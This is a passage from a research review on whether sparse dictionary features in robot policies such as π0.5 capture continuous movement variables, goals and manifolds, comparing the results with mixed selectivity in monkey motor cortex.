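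Changing a feature's strength gave more specific results. Jin and colleagues multiplied single features in π0.5's action network by up to 2 and measured how high the robot lifted a bowl. At 1.5 times normal strength, one feature raised the lift by 6.1 centimetres on one task, and another raised it by 7.2 centimetres on a different task. The robot completed all 50 attempts. This suggests that a dictionary direction can adjust a continuous part of a movement. However, the researchers screened six features on each task, and one of the two that worked came from the random sample, so the result doesn't show that their ranking finds features for height. It also doesn't show that these features affect only height.

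In one of Grant and colleagues' experiments, a feature's name was even less useful for predicting its effect. Removing features that distinguished tasks involving a particular concept left π0.5's success rate at 93%, while removing features that tracked the robot's commands lowered it by 14 percentage points. So the features that best identified a concept were not the ones the policy needed to move.

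Dictionaries did better with goals. When Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler, the robot completed the intended task in only 12 of 150 attempts. Adding a single vector for the goal in an early layer of the language model raised this to 113, while adding a random vector of the same size gave 6. In a slightly later layer, the goal vector worked in 74 attempts, and a version built from 32 dictionary entries worked in 64. The dictionary preserved most of the goal's direction, but it needed many entries to do so. The researchers calculated the goal vector from successful runs in the same scenes, so it may not work in new ones.

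This fits the prediction that goals suit a sparse dictionary better than movement variables do. The comparison is confounded, though, because the goal experiment added a vector to the language model, while most of the movement experiments removed features from the action network. Removing single features from the language model also had almost no effect in Jin and colleagues' study. If a policy spreads a goal over 32 entries, removing one should have little effect.

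### How a dictionary divides a curve

Continuous variables create a further problem for the idea that each feature has one meaning. Suppose a network represents the direction of a movement as a point on the circle $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. A dictionary with four entries, for right, up, left and down, can reproduce every point exactly if two entries may be active at once. For example, a movement at 30 degrees is about 0.87 times "right" plus 0.5 times "up".

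If only one entry may be active, the dictionary represents each point with the nearest entry. Eight evenly spaced entries then explain 95% of the variance, and each responds to a 45-degree range of directions. A researcher would find eight features with clear meanings, such as "up and to the left", although the network stores one variable in two dimensions.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested sparse dictionaries on artificial data. They placed 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, spirals and line segments, in a space of 128 dimensions, and made each data point a sum of points from a few of them. They then trained dictionaries of 512 entries that differed in how many entries could be active at once. When about four could be active, small fixed groups of entries reproduced whole manifolds best. With fewer, the dictionary split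 the manifolds into pieces. With more, many redundant entries were active at each point, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

The best number depends on how many manifolds are present at once and how many dimensions each one needs, so four won't necessarily suit robot policies. Bhalla and colleagues found mostly dilution in the language model Llama-3.1-8B, where reconstructing a manifold took many more entries than it had dimensions. For the manifold of calendar years, some entries responded to the last digit and so became active every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade.

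Bhalla and colleagues compare these entries to tuned neurons. The resemblance is especially close in the four-entry example, where the coefficient of "right" is $\cos\theta$ when that is positive and zero otherwise. It follows the upper half of the cosine curve that Georgopoulos and colleagues fitted to neurons in motor cortex. A dictionary can produce a population of direction-tuned features from any circle, whether or not the network has separate parts for separate directions.

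Some of the features that Swann and colleagues classed as memorised could be pieces of a manifold too. The layout of a scene can vary continuously from one episode to the next but may change little within an episode. A dictionary entry that covers one small range of layouts would then stay active throughout a few episodes and inactive in all the others. This matches their description of a memorised feature, even though the entry could belong to a general representation of where things are.

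A dictionary can also seem to have recovered a feature when it has only recovered the opposite one. The coefficients in these dictionaries can't be negative, so a variable such as sideways velocity needs one entry for left and another for right. If the dictionary has only "right", that entry will lie exactly along the line on which the network represents leftward movement, but it will never be active when the robot moves left. Bal found five pairs of opposite features like this in the small network. In each pair, one feature had an entry that could steer it but not detect it. A well-trained dictionary seemed to have recovered 22 features, but for 2 of them the matching entry was never active when the feature was present.

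Bhalla and colleagues reassemble a manifold from its pieces by checking which entries are active together and which exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active overall. Entries that jointly reproduce a manifold tend to be active at the same time, while entries that each cover a different piece rarely are. Comparing the entries' directions worked less well, because entries for neighbouring pieces need not point in similar directions. In Llama, the method found separate groups for colours, temperatures, political bias and, unexpectedly, uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still consider the method unreliable, since entries that respond to several things make the groups less distinct. For a robot policy, it could show whether "hand on the left" and "hand in the middle" are separate features or two pieces of one representation of hand position.

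### Many skills for one movement

Single neurons in motor cortex often respond to a combination of variables, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. These neurons are the counterpart of polysemantic units. Under the superposition hypothesis, a language model has such units because it represents more features than it has neurons, but this explanation fits motor cortex less well.

*Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* (Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues) provides the clearest evidence. Two monkeys pushed forward on a handle that did not move. The force set the height of a Pac-Man figure on a screen, and the monkeys had to keep the figure on a path of dots that scrolled towards it. The paths required 11 or 12 patterns of force, from steady pushes to oscillations of up to three cycles per second. Since the arm stayed still and pushed in only one direction,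 force and its rate of change determined nearly everything about the movement.

The researchers recorded 1,257 neurons in one monkey and 864 in the other. They also recorded 134 motor units, groups of muscle fibres each driven by a single neuron in the spinal cord. Four dimensions accounted for 90% of the variance in the motor units, but it took more than 75 to account for as much in motor cortex. Few cortical neurons followed the force consistently. For instance, one followed it only when it changed quickly, and another was active only during slow changes. A decoder could still recover the force accurately from the whole population.

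Amematsro and colleagues explain this by proposing that the monkeys used several subskills. When the force changed slowly, the monkeys corrected their errors as they arose. For fast oscillations, they seemed to rely on a learned pattern, because an error in the size of a push would disappear and then return in the next cycle. Groups of activity patterns appeared in motor cortex when the monkeys used a subskill that required them and were absent otherwise. As a result, neural activity could differ greatly between two moments when the monkey was pushing equally hard.

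The skills are sparse in the way a dictionary needs, but the force is always present. A dictionary trained on such activity might therefore find features for "correcting errors slowly" or "producing a fast rhythm" instead of one for force. The general features that Swann and colleagues found in π0.5, such as carrying an object, also describe phases of a task more than quantities like speed or joint angle.

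The recordings don't show superposition, since 75 dimensions are far fewer than the number of recorded neurons. Neurons in this task responded to mixtures of patterns even though the population had more than enough neurons to keep the patterns separate. This matches Shi and colleagues' example of two features on perpendicular directions rotated away from the units' own axes. A monkey's full repertoire of movements might fill far more dimensions, as Amematsro and colleagues expect, and the population could then have few neurons to spare.

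Their explanation for mixed activity is that different subskills need different rules for how the activity changes next, so the same state can't serve two of them without high tangling. Placing each subskill in its own region of activation space solves this, even when the subskills produce the same force. A sparse dictionary might detect which region the activity is in, but it would not reveal the rule that applies there.
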